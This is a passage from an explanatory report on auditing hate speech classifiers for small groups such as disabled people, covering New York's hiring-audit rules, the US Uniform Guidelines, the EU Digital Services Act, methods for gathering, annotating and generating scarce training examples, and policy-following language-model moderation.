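Auditors of hate speech classifiers can usually choose the minimum group size and decide what to publish about groups below it. Auditors of hiring tools have less freedom, because US hiring rules have dealt with small groups since 1978. Those rules concern job applicants and leave out disability, but they set out what an auditor or employer must do when a group is too small to assess.

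### New York's 2% provision

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website.

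The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. The selection rate is the share of a category's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then works out

impact ratio = the category's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected category

For tools that give scores, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of people in each category who score above the overall median. The rule sets no minimum ratio, so it does not stop an employer from using a tool with a very low ratio, as long as the employer publishes that ratio.

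The auditor must do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rule takes these categories from the EEO-1, a federal report on the make-up of a company's workforce. They do not include disability. The list is a minimum, so an auditor could add it, but the employer would first have to know which applicants are disabled.

If a category makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave it out of the impact ratios. The published summary must then include the auditor's justification, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate. DCWP added this provision after a round of public comments, which are collected on its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. They include submissions on small samples from the companies Holistic AI and retrain.ai.

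The exclusion removes very little information, because anyone can calculate the missing ratio by dividing the category's published rate by the highest one. By contrast, research benchmarks that drop a small group have usually published no result for it.

### What one applicant can change

DCWP's rule includes an example audit with 2,571 applicants in 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The tool selected 215 of 412 white men, the highest rate, and 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. The women's impact ratio is

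(7 / 17) ÷ (215 / 412) = 0.789

Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and this is the only one of the 14 that falls below it. Here is how the result changes if the tool selects one woman fewer, one more or two more:

| Native American or Alaska Native women selected | Selection rate | Their impact ratio | Black men's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 17 | 35.3% | 0.68 | 0.81 |
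| 7 of 17 (DCWP's example) | 41.2% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 8 of 17 | 47.1% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 9 of 17 | 52.9% | 1.00 | 0.79 |

One more selection raises the women's ratio from a warning level to 0.90, well above 0.8. Two more selections in total make them the most selected category, so every other category's ratio is then calculated against the selection rate of a group of 17 people. The ratio for Black men falls below 0.8, although the tool still selects 95 of 226 of them.

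If the tool selected each of these women with a probability of 52.2%, the same as for the white men, a group of 17 would still have a ratio below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. The ratio of 0.789 is therefore weak evidence of bias. Because the women are only 0.7% of the applicants, the auditor could leave out their ratio, and the official table would then contain no ratio below 0.8. An employer would presumably prefer that table whether or not the tool was biased.

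But a percentage is a poor guide to which groups are too small. In DCWP's other example, four of the 168 applicants are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to calculate their ratio. Three of the four scored above the median, so their ratio is 1.00. If one of those three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67.

At a large employer, by contrast, an auditor could leave out a category with enough applications to measure its selection rate precisely. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications in its 2022 fiscal year. In an audit of that size, the auditor could leave out a category with 7,300 applications, whose selection rate would have a margin of error of only about one percentage point.

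### The Uniform Guidelines and the size of the workforce

The 0.8 benchmark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. Under this "four-fifths rule", agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure puts a group at a disadvantage (EEOC, 2024).

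A difference that satisfies the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A difference that violates the rule may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The 7 of 17 in DCWP's example would very likely fall under this second exception.

The guidelines also have a 2% threshold, but it is based on a group's share of workers, while New York's is based on its share of the audit data. Under the EEOC's *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016), employers with more than 100 staff should check for adverse impact at least once a year for each racial or ethnic group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce. If a company advertises where few members of a group will see it, that group might make up 5% of local workers but only 1% of applicants. New York's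 rule would then let the auditor leave out the group's impact ratio, even though the guidelines call for a check.

The same choice makes a very large difference for disability. In the study by Silva and colleagues, attacks on disabled people were 0.19% of the hateful tweets, far below any 2% cutoff. But the World Health Organization estimates that about 16% of the world's people have a significant disability, so a cutoff based on population would not exempt them. It would exempt Jews, who are about 0.2% of the world's population and attract a great deal of hate speech. Neither percentage seems a good way to decide which groups to audit for moderation, and using the list in the platform's own policy avoids the problem.

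Under the guidelines, an employer whose numbers are too small can look at results over a longer period, or at results from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. If there have been too few selections to judge, the employer should keep collecting data until there are enough or the job has changed substantially. If an employer has kept no records and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

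That last provision gives employers a reason to collect data. Builders of hate speech classifiers currently have nearly the opposite incentive, because nobody can show that a classifier fails a group if there are no test posts for that group.

None of this applies to disability. The guidelines expressly exclude age discrimination and employers' duties under the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination by federal agencies and by organisations that receive federal contracts or funds.

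### The guidelines' uncertain future

The guidelines may not remain in effect much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that they are unconstitutional, while noting that they were still in effect. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The opinion's main argument is that employers who face liability for unequal results, whatever their intentions, will make decisions based on race to even out the numbers. One of its examples is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this was unlawful discrimination.

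Another objection in the opinion is that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. This objection is stronger when groups are small, because some of their ratios will fall below 0.8 by chance alone. The exception for small numbers partly answers the objection, but only if the people reading the ratios apply it.

OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind them in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree. The firm points out that employers would still be liable for disparate impact under the statute. By October the EEOC had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

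New York's rule follows the guidelines in its calculations but does not depend on them. However, its categories come from the EEO-1 report, which the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish. If the proposal becomes final, the city's definition of "category" will refer to a federal requirement that no longer exists, and it is unclear whether auditors could keep using the old list.

### What the Digital Services Act asks of platforms

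The EU's Digital Services Act, a regulation from 2022, places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Three of those duties could in principle reveal that a classifier fails a small group:

| Duty | What the platform must provide | Results for each protected group? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | A yearly analysis of systemic risks, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, and of how moderation systems affect them | Not required |
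| Independent audit (Article 37) | A yearly outside opinion on whether the platform meets its duties under the act | Not required |
| Transparency reports (Articles 15 and 42) | Indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | Not required; the breakdown is by official EU language |

The risk assessment comes closest to requiring a check on small groups, because it has to cover the right to non-discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter, which names disability. A platform that never considered disabled users would struggle to defend its assessment. But it could describe the risk of ableist abuse and list its policies and reporting tools without ever measuring what share of attacks on disabled people its classifier catches. An auditor could still find that the platform had met its duty.

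The act requires numbers in the transparency reports but doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to use. A platform could report the share of automated removals that it later reversed on appeal. That figure would leave out attacks the classifier missed and wrongful removals that users didn't appeal.

Still, the breakdown by language weakens one possible excuse for not reporting results by group, which is that some groups are too small. The act sets no minimum size for a language, so the largest platforms must report on Maltese, which has roughly half a million speakers and far fewer posts than German. EU lawmakers evidently thought a rough figure for a small language was better than none, and the same reasoning seems to apply to disability.

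The EU also has a voluntary code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which large platforms first signed in 2016 and which joined the Digital Services Act framework in 2025. To monitor it, outside organisations report posts to the platforms and record how many are removed and how fast. Past rounds broke down the results by ground of hatred, such as sexual orientation or antisemitism. The European Commission warned that this breakdown depends on which organisations take part and what they work on, so a small number for any ground may only mean that few people were looking for it. The code takes its definition of illegal hate speech from the 2008 Framework Decision, which omits disability, and from the national laws that implement it.

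Even a good result in this monitoring would show little about a classifier, because the monitoring measures only what a platform does after somebody reports a post. A classifier's recall also depends on posts that may never have been reported.

### Whether small groups should be exempt

The best argument for a minimum group size comes from DCWP's table, where one decision can move a ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. Publishing such an unstable ratio invites people to draw conclusions from noise. An employer might abandon a fair tool or keep a biased one because of a chance result. Similarly, a platform might lower its flagging threshold for posts about a group because of three missed posts, and then wrongly flag hundreds of harmless ones.

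Privacy can hardly be the purpose of New York's provision on small categories, because the rule still requires the published summary to give the number of applicants and the selection rate, however small the category is. If a summary lists three applicants in a category and a selection rate of 0%, anyone who knows one of the three learns that the tool rejected them.

Hate speech audits mostly avoid the privacy problem, because their categories describe whom a post attacks or mentions. Reporting that a classifier caught 2 of 20 attacks on disabled people doesn't reveal anyone's disability. But to measure how often it wrongly removes posts *by* disabled people, a platform would need health information about its users. Measuring wrongful removals of posts *about* disability avoids this, although it misses disabled people's posts on other subjects.

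The main objection to a minimum group size in audits is that it leaves out the groups least able to show harm by other means. A group with few members in the data is also likely to have few complaints on file and few researchers studying it, so an audit may be the only source of evidence of any harm to it.

A cutoff based only on the number of posts can also hide large failures. It treats 18 misses out of 20 the same as 6 out of 20, although only the first is clear evidence of a failure. The Uniform Guidelines handle this better than New York's rule because their exception covers differences that are both based on small numbers and not statistically significant.

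Both sides can get most of what they want if the auditor publishes the counts for every group and uses the cutoff only to decide which groups to mark as "not assessed".

### Whether disability can be averaged

Some disability scholars have a deeper objection that more data would not resolve. Shari Trewin, then an accessibility researcher at IBM, argued in 2018 that the usual fairness tests work poorly for disability. They compare outcomes for a well-defined group, but disability takes many forms, varies in severity and can change over time. Many people also keep their disability private, with good reason.

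Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, argues that on a plot of people's needs, most people cluster in the middle, while disabled people are scattered around the edge, often further from each other than from the middle. A system that learns from averages will favour the cluster. Adding disabled people to the data in their true proportions doesn't fix this, because each of them is still an outlier.

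US law partly reflects this view. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids unjustified tests that tend to screen out "an individual with a disability" or a whole class, so an applicant doesn't need a selection rate to bring a claim. New York's rule also addresses individuals by requiring employers to tell candidates how to request a reasonable accommodation or a different selection process, though it doesn't require employers to provide the different process.

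Some of this clearly applies to hate speech. Hutchinson and colleagues found that toxicity scores rose by different amounts for different types of disability, and mockery of an intellectual disability has little in common with a demand that someone prove they need a wheelchair. Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 attacks on disabled people. It catches 95% of the 70 that use insults about intellectual disability, but only 45% of the 30 that target deaf and autistic people. Recall for disability as a whole is then 80%, and readers can't tell from that figure that the classifier misses more than half of the attacks on deaf and autistic people.

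But the argument is a much better reason to distrust a good average than to avoid calculating one. If recall for disability as a whole is 10%, recall for at least one kind of attack must be 10% or less, however varied the category is. A bad average therefore shows a real problem, which an auditor who refused to calculate it would have missed.

Trewin and Treviranus are mainly concerned with systems that judge disabled people themselves, such as a video interview tool that misreads an unusual way of speaking. A hate speech classifier judges posts, and people who write hateful posts often make no distinctions among those they attack. The post "Disabled people should not be allowed to vote", for example, attacks disabled people as a single group, so "disability" is a sensible category for attacks like this one.

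Other categories are varied too. New York requires audits to report a ratio for "Asian" people, though the category covers people with very different languages, histories and experiences of discrimination. Variety may justify reporting more detail, but it would be odd to leave out disability alone for that reason.

If splitting the category would leave too few posts for percentages, the auditor can publish the overall figure and describe individual failures, for example by listing the kinds of attack the classifier missed. These descriptions need no minimum number of posts, and they would preserve some of what Treviranus fears an average will erase.

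### What moderation can borrow from hiring

New York's requirement to justify excluding a group and still publish its count and rate would apply almost unchanged to hate speech classifiers. It would add one row of counts to the results table.

The rule on unknown cases would also help in audits of content moderation. In DCWP's larger example, the summary has to mention 250 people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. Hate speech datasets often don't record the target of a post, and an auditor who reported "400 hateful posts with no recorded target" would at least show how many attacks on disabled people might have gone uncounted.

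New York also lets employers pool their data, but an employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own records. Platforms could pool test posts about rare targets under the same condition, so that a platform couldn't claim a good result that came entirely from other platforms' users. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, an employer may use test data, but the audit summary must explain why and describe where the data came from. Auditors who rely on template sentences such as HateCheck's could reasonably follow the same rule.

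The impact ratio used in hiring audits should not be applied to content moderation, because it compares how often a tool selects people from different groups without accounting for who was qualified. If a classifier flags 2% of posts about disability and 6% of posts about religion, the ratio is 0.33, but this could mean that posts about religion are hateful more often.

Applying the four-fifths rule to recall instead would correct that mistake and introduce another. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of attacks on religious groups and 80% of attacks on disabled people:

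| | Religion | Disability | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 95% | 80% | Ratio of 0.84, which passes |
| Attacks missed | 5% | 20% | Four times as many missed |

The classifier passes, although an attack on a disabled person is four times as likely to get through. It would also pass if it let through 95% of harmless posts about religion and 80% of those about disability, although it would wrongly block the posts about disability four times as often. When success rates are high, their ratio makes large differences in error rates look small, so an auditor should compare the error rates directly.

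The reason hiring audits leave out disability doesn't apply to content moderation either. Employers often don't know which applicants are disabled and may have no right to ask, but annotators can usually tell from reading a post that it attacks disabled people.

Publication rules also need enforcement. In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller found DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", with errors in its compliance reviews and problems in how it handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The largest platforms already pay for a yearly audit under the Digital Services Act. If regulators required results by group, those auditors could start by checking that every group named in the platform's policy has a row in the results table.

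## Finding or generating more examples for a scarce group

An audit can show that a classifier misses attacks on disabled people, but fixing the problem usually takes more examples. Developers can search for more real posts, ask disabled people to label them, generate artificial posts, or give the existing posts more weight in training. New real posts add information about how people attack the group. Generated posts can only recombine the existing posts and what the language model learned elsewhere, and reweighting adds no information.

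### Searching without a word list

A longer keyword search finds more posts with the slurs on the list, but it misses hateful posts that contain none of them, such as "Must be nice to get a parking space for being lazy". According to *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), which describes a hate speech detection contest, models that do best on keyword-built datasets do much worse on data collected with different keywords.

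*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) uses two methods from search engine research, where relevant documents are also rare. Both methods start from a large random sample of tweets, with no keyword filter.

One method, pooling, uses classifiers trained on older datasets to choose which tweets people should label. The team trained five kinds of model on each of five datasets and had each of the resulting 25 classifiers score every tweet in the sample. A tweet entered the pool if any classifier scored it above a threshold. The team then drew tweets from the pool at random, because the highest-scoring tweets were less varied.

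Rahman and colleagues had crowdworkers label 4,999 pooled tweets, then discarded 274 with inconsistent answers. Of the rest, 14.1% were hateful, compared with 5.0% in Founta and colleagues' dataset, which combined keywords with random sampling. To measure variety, they divided the number of hateful tweets without a known hate word by the number with one. This ratio was 14.6% for the pooled tweets and 10.4% for Founta's dataset.

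That is a modest improvement, since the percentages imply that about 582 of the 667 hateful tweets still contained a known hate word. The tweets without one were also hard to learn from. A BERT model trained on the new data caught 65 of 119 hateful test tweets with a hate word, but only 4 of 15 without one.

The other method, active learning, needs no older datasets. The builder trains a simple classifier on a few labelled posts, asks people to label the post it scores as most likely to be hateful, retrains it and repeats. Rahman and colleagues tried this on tweets they had already labelled, starting with five hateful and five harmless ones. After going through half of the tweets, they had found about 80% of the hateful ones, compared with the roughly 50% that random labelling would have found. A version that picked the tweets with the least certain predictions did worse, especially early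 on.

The test used a pool that already contained a lot of hate speech. Rahman and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 3% of tweets in a random sample are hateful. In such a sample, a weak early classifier could waste many labels.

Rahman and colleagues don't report results for each target group, but active learning looks like the better choice for disability. Pooling misses the same kinds of hate as the datasets behind it. If none of the 25 classifiers has learned to recognise ableism without slurs, none will add it to the pool. With active learning, the builder chooses the starting examples, which could be 20 ableist remarks without slurs, supplied by disabled people. The classifier could search for attacks on disabled people instead of hate in general. Replies to disabled people's accounts would be a good place to search.

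Active learning can keep selecting posts that resemble its starting examples. If each new batch contains only familiar kinds of remark, the builder should label a few hundred replies that the classifier scored low and see what it missed. Posts found through active learning also make a poor test set, because a similar classifier was already able to find them.

### Annotation by disabled people

A search only finds candidate sentences, and people still have to judge which ones attack the group. For *AUTALIC*, nine volunteers labelled 2,400 sentences from 192 Reddit communities, with three volunteers labelling each sentence. At least three of the nine identified as neurodivergent, a term that covers autism, ADHD and other conditions, so disabled people did only part of the labelling. All nine attended an orientation on the history of prejudice against autistic people and received a glossary.

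The annotators still often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.25. Of 100 highly disputed sentences, 48 used medical language or stereotypes about autism. Whether such a sentence is ableist can depend on whether the writer is autistic, which the annotators often couldn't tell.

The researchers then tested several classifiers on the data:

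| Classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.20 |
| BERT, not trained on these sentences | 0.43 |
| BERT, trained on these sentences | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek, best result with a prompt | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3, best result with a prompt | 0.34 |

Training on the sentences clearly helped BERT, but the F1 of 0.90 may overstate its performance. About 90% of the sentences are not ableist, so if this F1 is an average weighted by class size, a classifier that flagged nothing would score about 0.85. The test set had only about 48 ableist sentences, and the researchers warn that the trained model still produced many false positives. The prompted models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters and are well behind current ones.

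The harmless sentences may be as valuable as the ableist ones. Four of the five communities that supplied the most sentences are forums about autism or ADHD, where people describe their own lives. Llama 3 flagged 42 sentences that all the annotators had judged harmless, and 29 of those came from discussions among autistic people.

In a smaller study in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, six annotators, four of them neurodivergent, redesigned the labels. Their first scheme separated implicit from explicit ableism, and agreement was worse than chance, at −0.3. Agreement rose to 0.2 after they added a label for unrelated sentences, and later reached a moderate level. The annotators came to prefer choosing between "anti-autistic" and "not anti-autistic", which also produced the highest agreement. Asking them which of two sentences was more ableist took twice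 as long and produced the lowest agreement.

Each round used different sentences, so some of the improvement may have come from easier sentences. Discussion can also lead annotators to agree without improving their labels. In groups, the annotators felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist". Builders can check for this by having people label alone first, keeping those labels, and seeing whether discussion moves most of them in one direction.

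Recruiting disabled annotators achieves little if a majority vote then overrules them. Before combining the labels, the builder should compare the disabled annotators' labels with everyone else's and read the posts on which the two groups disagree.

This work can also harm the people who do it, since they spend hours reading abuse aimed at people like themselves. Rahman and colleagues knew of no research on how frequent exposure to hate speech affects annotators, but they cite a project in which people who labelled news articles had nightmares. The *AUTALIC* team gave content warnings, aimed for 200 sentences a week and let annotators withdraw at any time. Resignations and increasingly erratic labels are late signs of harm, so limiting the workload from the start is better. It is also fairer to pay people than to rely on volunteers, as *AUTALIC* did.

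### Generated posts and edited copies

Builders can also use language models to write new examples. ToxiGen, an early large attempt from 2022, gave GPT-3 prompts that people had refined and had it produce implicitly hateful sentences. Casula and Tonelli later asked whether artificial posts help with rare targets in particular.

They simulated a builder with little data by drawing 1,000 random posts from the Berkeley corpus, which has labels for seven targets. They then added about 30,000 artificial posts and trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, to separate hateful posts from harmless ones. They produced the artificial posts in two main ways:

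- *Edited copies.* A program replaces words with synonyms, or inserts, swaps or deletes words at random. "He only says he's ill to get out of work" might become "He only says ill he's to get out of work".
- *Generated posts.* A language model writes new posts. Casula and Tonelli used four models (OPT, OPT-IML, T5 and Flan-T5). They either trained each model on the 1,000 posts or showed it three examples, and either named a target or didn't, which gave 16 combinations.

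A generator can produce a harmless post when it is meant to produce a hateful one, so they also trained a classifier on the original 1,000 posts and discarded generated posts that it labeled differently than intended. For comparison, they trained one model on the 1,000 posts alone and another on the same posts repeated to make 31,000. The table shows F1 for hateful posts, averaged over five runs. The last column shows results for the mixture with the best overall score, which was half edited copies and half posts from a T5 model that was given the target.

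| Target | 1,000 posts | Repeated posts | Edited copies | Edited copies and T5 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.799 | 0.808 |
| Religion | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.628 |
| Origin | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.582 | 0.596 |
| Race | 0.696 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.778 |
| Gender | 0.635 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.695 |
| Sexuality | 0.756 | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.815 |
| Age | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.588 |

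F1 for disability rose by 0.110, and edited copies alone provided 0.101 of that. The best mixture used OPT and reached 0.812. Generated posts without edited copies did worse, with F1 ranging from 0.690, slightly below the score with no added examples, to 0.791, depending on the combination.

Casula and Tonelli added artificial posts for every target, so these gains don't show what would happen if a builder added them only for disability. Some of the improvement for disability could come from training on more hate speech in general. Disability is also one of the rarer targets in the corpus, yet it had the second-highest score before any posts were added, so scarcity alone doesn't explain a low starting score.

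Realistic posts were not necessarily more useful. Two annotators read 1,120 of the generated posts and judged none of those from one T5 combination realistic, yet that combination gave the best overall result of any that used generated posts alone. The most realistic posts, 86% of which passed as human, barely improved on the original 1,000. Casula and Tonelli could not explain this, but it means a builder can't tell how useful generated data will be just by reading it.

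Someone still has to read the generated posts to check their labels. When the researchers named a target, only 36% to 66% of the posts were about that target, excluding one combination that produced nonsense. A builder who asked for 1,000 posts about disability and trusted the tags could end up with several hundred about something else.

The filter also discards any hateful post that the classifier trained on the original data misclassifies as harmless. If those 1,000 posts contain no ableism in the form of pity, the filter will probably reject the examples that would improve the classifier most. A person should review a sample of the rejected posts.

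Another risk is that the classifier learns to recognise the generator's style instead of the hate. This can happen when most hateful posts about disability come from a generator and most harmless ones come from real people. The classifier will then score well on generated test posts and poorly on real ones. Generating harmless posts about disability as well reduces this risk.

A good result on real posts may not carry over to other data. On HateCheck's sentences about disabled people, F1 was 0.113 with the original posts and 0.463 with edited copies. The T5 mixture that did best on the Berkeley corpus reached 0.323, while a mixture with OPT reached 0.533. Results varied a lot between runs, but a builder who chose a method based on one dataset could easily choose the wrong one for another.

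Newer work uses more capable generators and covers more groups. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on generated posts about 34 groups, and it reached an F1 of 0.78 for cognitive disability. Training only on posts about cognitive disability gave an F1 of 0.43. However, the larger set had over 30 times as many posts, and the test posts were also machine-written.

### Copies that leak into the test set

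Edited copies create the same danger as duplicate posts, but on a larger scale. If a builder makes 30 edited copies of each post and then splits the data randomly into training and test sets, almost every test post will have a near-identical version in the training set.

Something similar may have happened in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (Nge, Su and colleagues, 2026). After the team added edited copies of sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, a simple word-based classifier's accuracy rose from 89.7% to 98.2%, and the average of its F1 scores for hateful and harmless sentences rose from 0.558 to 0.982. But only 11% of the original sentences are hateful, and with that mix, an accuracy of 98.2% allows an average F1 of at most about 0.96. The reported scores fit a test set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences. Nge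 and colleagues describe adding copies only to the training data, but they evaluated this classifier by cross-validation within that data, so copies may have ended up in both the training and test portions.

To prevent this, the builder has to set the test posts aside first and copy only the rest. With cross-validation, the builder must make new copies for each split, using only its training part. Posts from public datasets can leak too, because a pretrained classifier may already have trained on them. For this reason, *HateModerate* (2023), a test of hate speech detectors against platform policy, kept only newly created test posts that were not in any tested model's training data.

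A builder can also check whether a random split is too easy by grouping similar posts and putting each group entirely in the training set or the test set. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023), one version of this method consistently produced far lower test scores than a random split.

### Making the existing posts count for more

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each post by a weight w:

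total loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + …

The invented corpus described earlier has 48 attacks on disabled people among 8,000 training posts. If all posts are weighted equally, those attacks make up 0.6% of the total weight in the loss. Giving each attack ten times the weight of other posts raises that share to 5.7%. Oversampling, which here means including each attack ten times in the training data, has nearly the same effect.

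Neither method adds vocabulary. Suppose 2% of attacks on disabled people accuse someone of faking. The chance that a random sample of 50 attacks contains no such accusation is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

Repeating the 50 posts 20 times gives 1,000 rows of data, but the chance is still 36%. Labelling another 150 attacks cuts the chance to about 2%.

Repeating the training posts raised F1 for disability from 0.698 to 0.732 in Casula and Tonelli's experiment. But they repeated all 1,000 posts, so each group's share of the data stayed the same. Each pass through the data also had 31 times as many rows, so the gain may simply have come from longer training.

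Heavier weights can make wrongful flags more common. In the earlier word-counting example, the word "disabled" multiplied the odds of hate by 36. If the builder repeats only the 40 hateful posts with that word ten times, the multiplier rises to about 265. Repeating the 10 harmless posts with the word ten times as well lowers it to about 27. So the builder should give hateful and harmless posts about disability the same extra weight, and check the false positive rate after each change.

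Nge and colleagues' results also give reason for caution, although they balanced hateful posts against harmless ones, not target groups against each other. They combined weighting with SMOTE, an oversampling method that blends similar examples. On a dataset of mostly implicit hate, accuracy fell for all six models, with DistilBERT dropping from 69% to 48%. Average F1 rose for the two largest models and fell for the other four. On a combined dataset, the method made almost no difference.

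Worst-group training changes the weights automatically. Instead of reducing the average loss over all posts, it tries to reduce the highest average loss of any group. A common version updates each group's weight q after every step:

new q ∝ q × e^(η × group loss)

where η sets how fast the weights change. Suppose two groups start with a weight of 0.5 each, η is 1, and the loss is 1.2 for posts about disability and 0.3 for all others. After one step, the weights are about 0.71 and 0.29, so the next step concentrates on disability.

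A large model can memorise all 48 attacks. The group's training loss then falls almost to zero and its weight drops, although the classifier may still miss most new attacks. High recall on the training posts and low recall on the test posts would reveal this. Wrong labels cause the opposite problem, because their loss stays high and training keeps focusing on them. Results for other groups can also get worse, as they did for some when *WILDS* trained a classifier with particular attention to comments mentioning Black people.

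### What to try first on a small budget

The methods that add the most information are also the most expensive, so a small team should start with a few cheap experiments and save the rest of its money for real posts.

1. Set aside real test posts about the group, both hateful and harmless, preferably from a different source than the training posts. Without them, the team can't tell whether any remedy works.
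2. Try edited copies and a moderate weight, applied to hateful and harmless posts alike. This takes little more than computing time, and edited copies gave most of the improvement in Casula and Tonelli's experiment. If recall doesn't rise on the test posts, or wrongful flags rise too much, drop them.
3. Spend most of the budget on active learning, with disabled people supplying the starting examples and labelling the results. This is the best way to find kinds of attack that nobody put on a word list. The team should keep the harmless posts it turns up, and retrain after each batch.
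4. Generate posts only for kinds of attack that are still missing. Generation is cheap, but somebody has to check the labels and targets, which takes time from the same annotators.
5. Leave worst-group training until the group has at least a few hundred varied examples, when the model is less likely to memorise them.

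## Moderation by language models that follow a written policy

Developers who can't find enough posts about a small group may need far fewer if they use a language model that reads the platform's policy. They put the policy and a post into the model's prompt and ask whether the post breaks the rules. If the policy names disability, the model has an instruction to protect disabled people, even though nobody has trained it on labelled attacks against them.

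Developers still need labelled posts to test whether the model follows that instruction. The model also relies on its earlier training to recognise ableism, and examples may be just as scarce there.

### How a policy can stand in for examples

Suppose a policy forbids calls to exclude people from political life because of a protected characteristic, and its list of characteristics includes disability. To judge "Disabled people should not be allowed to vote", the model has to recognise that voting is part of political life and that disabled people are on the list. It can do both with knowledge from pretraining. If the model must answer "yes" or "no", and the developer can see how probable it found each answer, the two probabilities give a score:

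score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

The platform can then choose a threshold, as with any other classifier.

Another approach is Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned on labelled data to sort text into categories of harm, including hate. Its definition of hate therefore depends heavily on those labels, and changing that definition can require new labels and more training. The two approaches overlap, since Llama Guard also receives a list of categories in its prompt, which developers can edit. But because of its fine-tuning, the model may still lean towards a category's original meaning.

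A policy can also describe kinds of ableism that are missing from the training data. "You walked fine yesterday, give the chair to someone who needs it" names no group, and a model whose policy forbids only "attacks based on disability" might let it through. The developer could add a sentence saying that accusing someone of faking a disability counts as an attack. Writing that sentence takes a minute, while finding 50 labelled accusations could take weeks, but the developer would still need some real accusations to check that the sentence works.

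### Adding and removing a group

Willats and colleagues built a system of this kind, the Contextual Policy Engine, at the company Contextual AI. For each post, it searches a detailed hate speech policy for the most relevant passages and gives them to a language model. The model returns a verdict, the kind of hate, the group attacked and an explanation. The policy includes some borderline examples, but the team did not train the system on labelled posts.

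On HateCheck's template sentences, the system caught 99.3% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 43 of the 1,165 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, judged only on its hate category, missed 494 of the 2,563 hateful sentences. Before testing the system on the added sentences about Trump voters, furries and homeless people, the team put those groups in its policy. These were the F1 scores, counting only the hate categories of the other services:

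| System | HateCheck's original groups | Trump voters | Furries | Homeless people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual Policy Engine | 0.988 | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.994 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.887 | 0.211 | 0.329 | 0.651 |
| Perspective | 0.851 | 0.086 | 0.208 | 0.132 |

OpenAI's score of 0.873 for furries is about the same as the 0.87 a system would get by flagging every sentence about the new groups. The comparison also favours the Contextual Policy Engine, because it was the only system told to protect the new groups. Llama Guard ran with its default settings, so its low scores don't measure how well it would follow an edited list of categories.

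The removal test is more convincing because it compares the same system with and without a group in its policy. With all three groups in the policy, the system caught at least 94% of the attacks on each. When the team removed a group from the policy, the system flagged only 13 of 460 sentences about Trump voters, 4 of 460 about furries and 7 of 460 about homeless people.

Leaving a group out of a policy may therefore do more damage than leaving it out of training data. A trained classifier often catches some attacks on a group missing from its training data, but this system followed its policy and let nearly all of them through. However, an omission from a policy is easy to see and quick to correct.

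Removing one group also changed how the system treated another:

| Policy | Attacks on Trump voters caught | Harmless sentences about Trump voters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Protects all three groups | 333 of 354 (94%) | 16 of 106 (15%) |
| Leaves out furries | 306 of 354 (86%) | 26 of 106 (25%) |
| Leaves out homeless people | 301 of 354 (85%) | 16 of 106 (15%) |

Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions in the policy caused this, but they did not test the idea. A platform that edits its entry on serious disease should also retest posts about disability, even if it has not changed the entry on disability.

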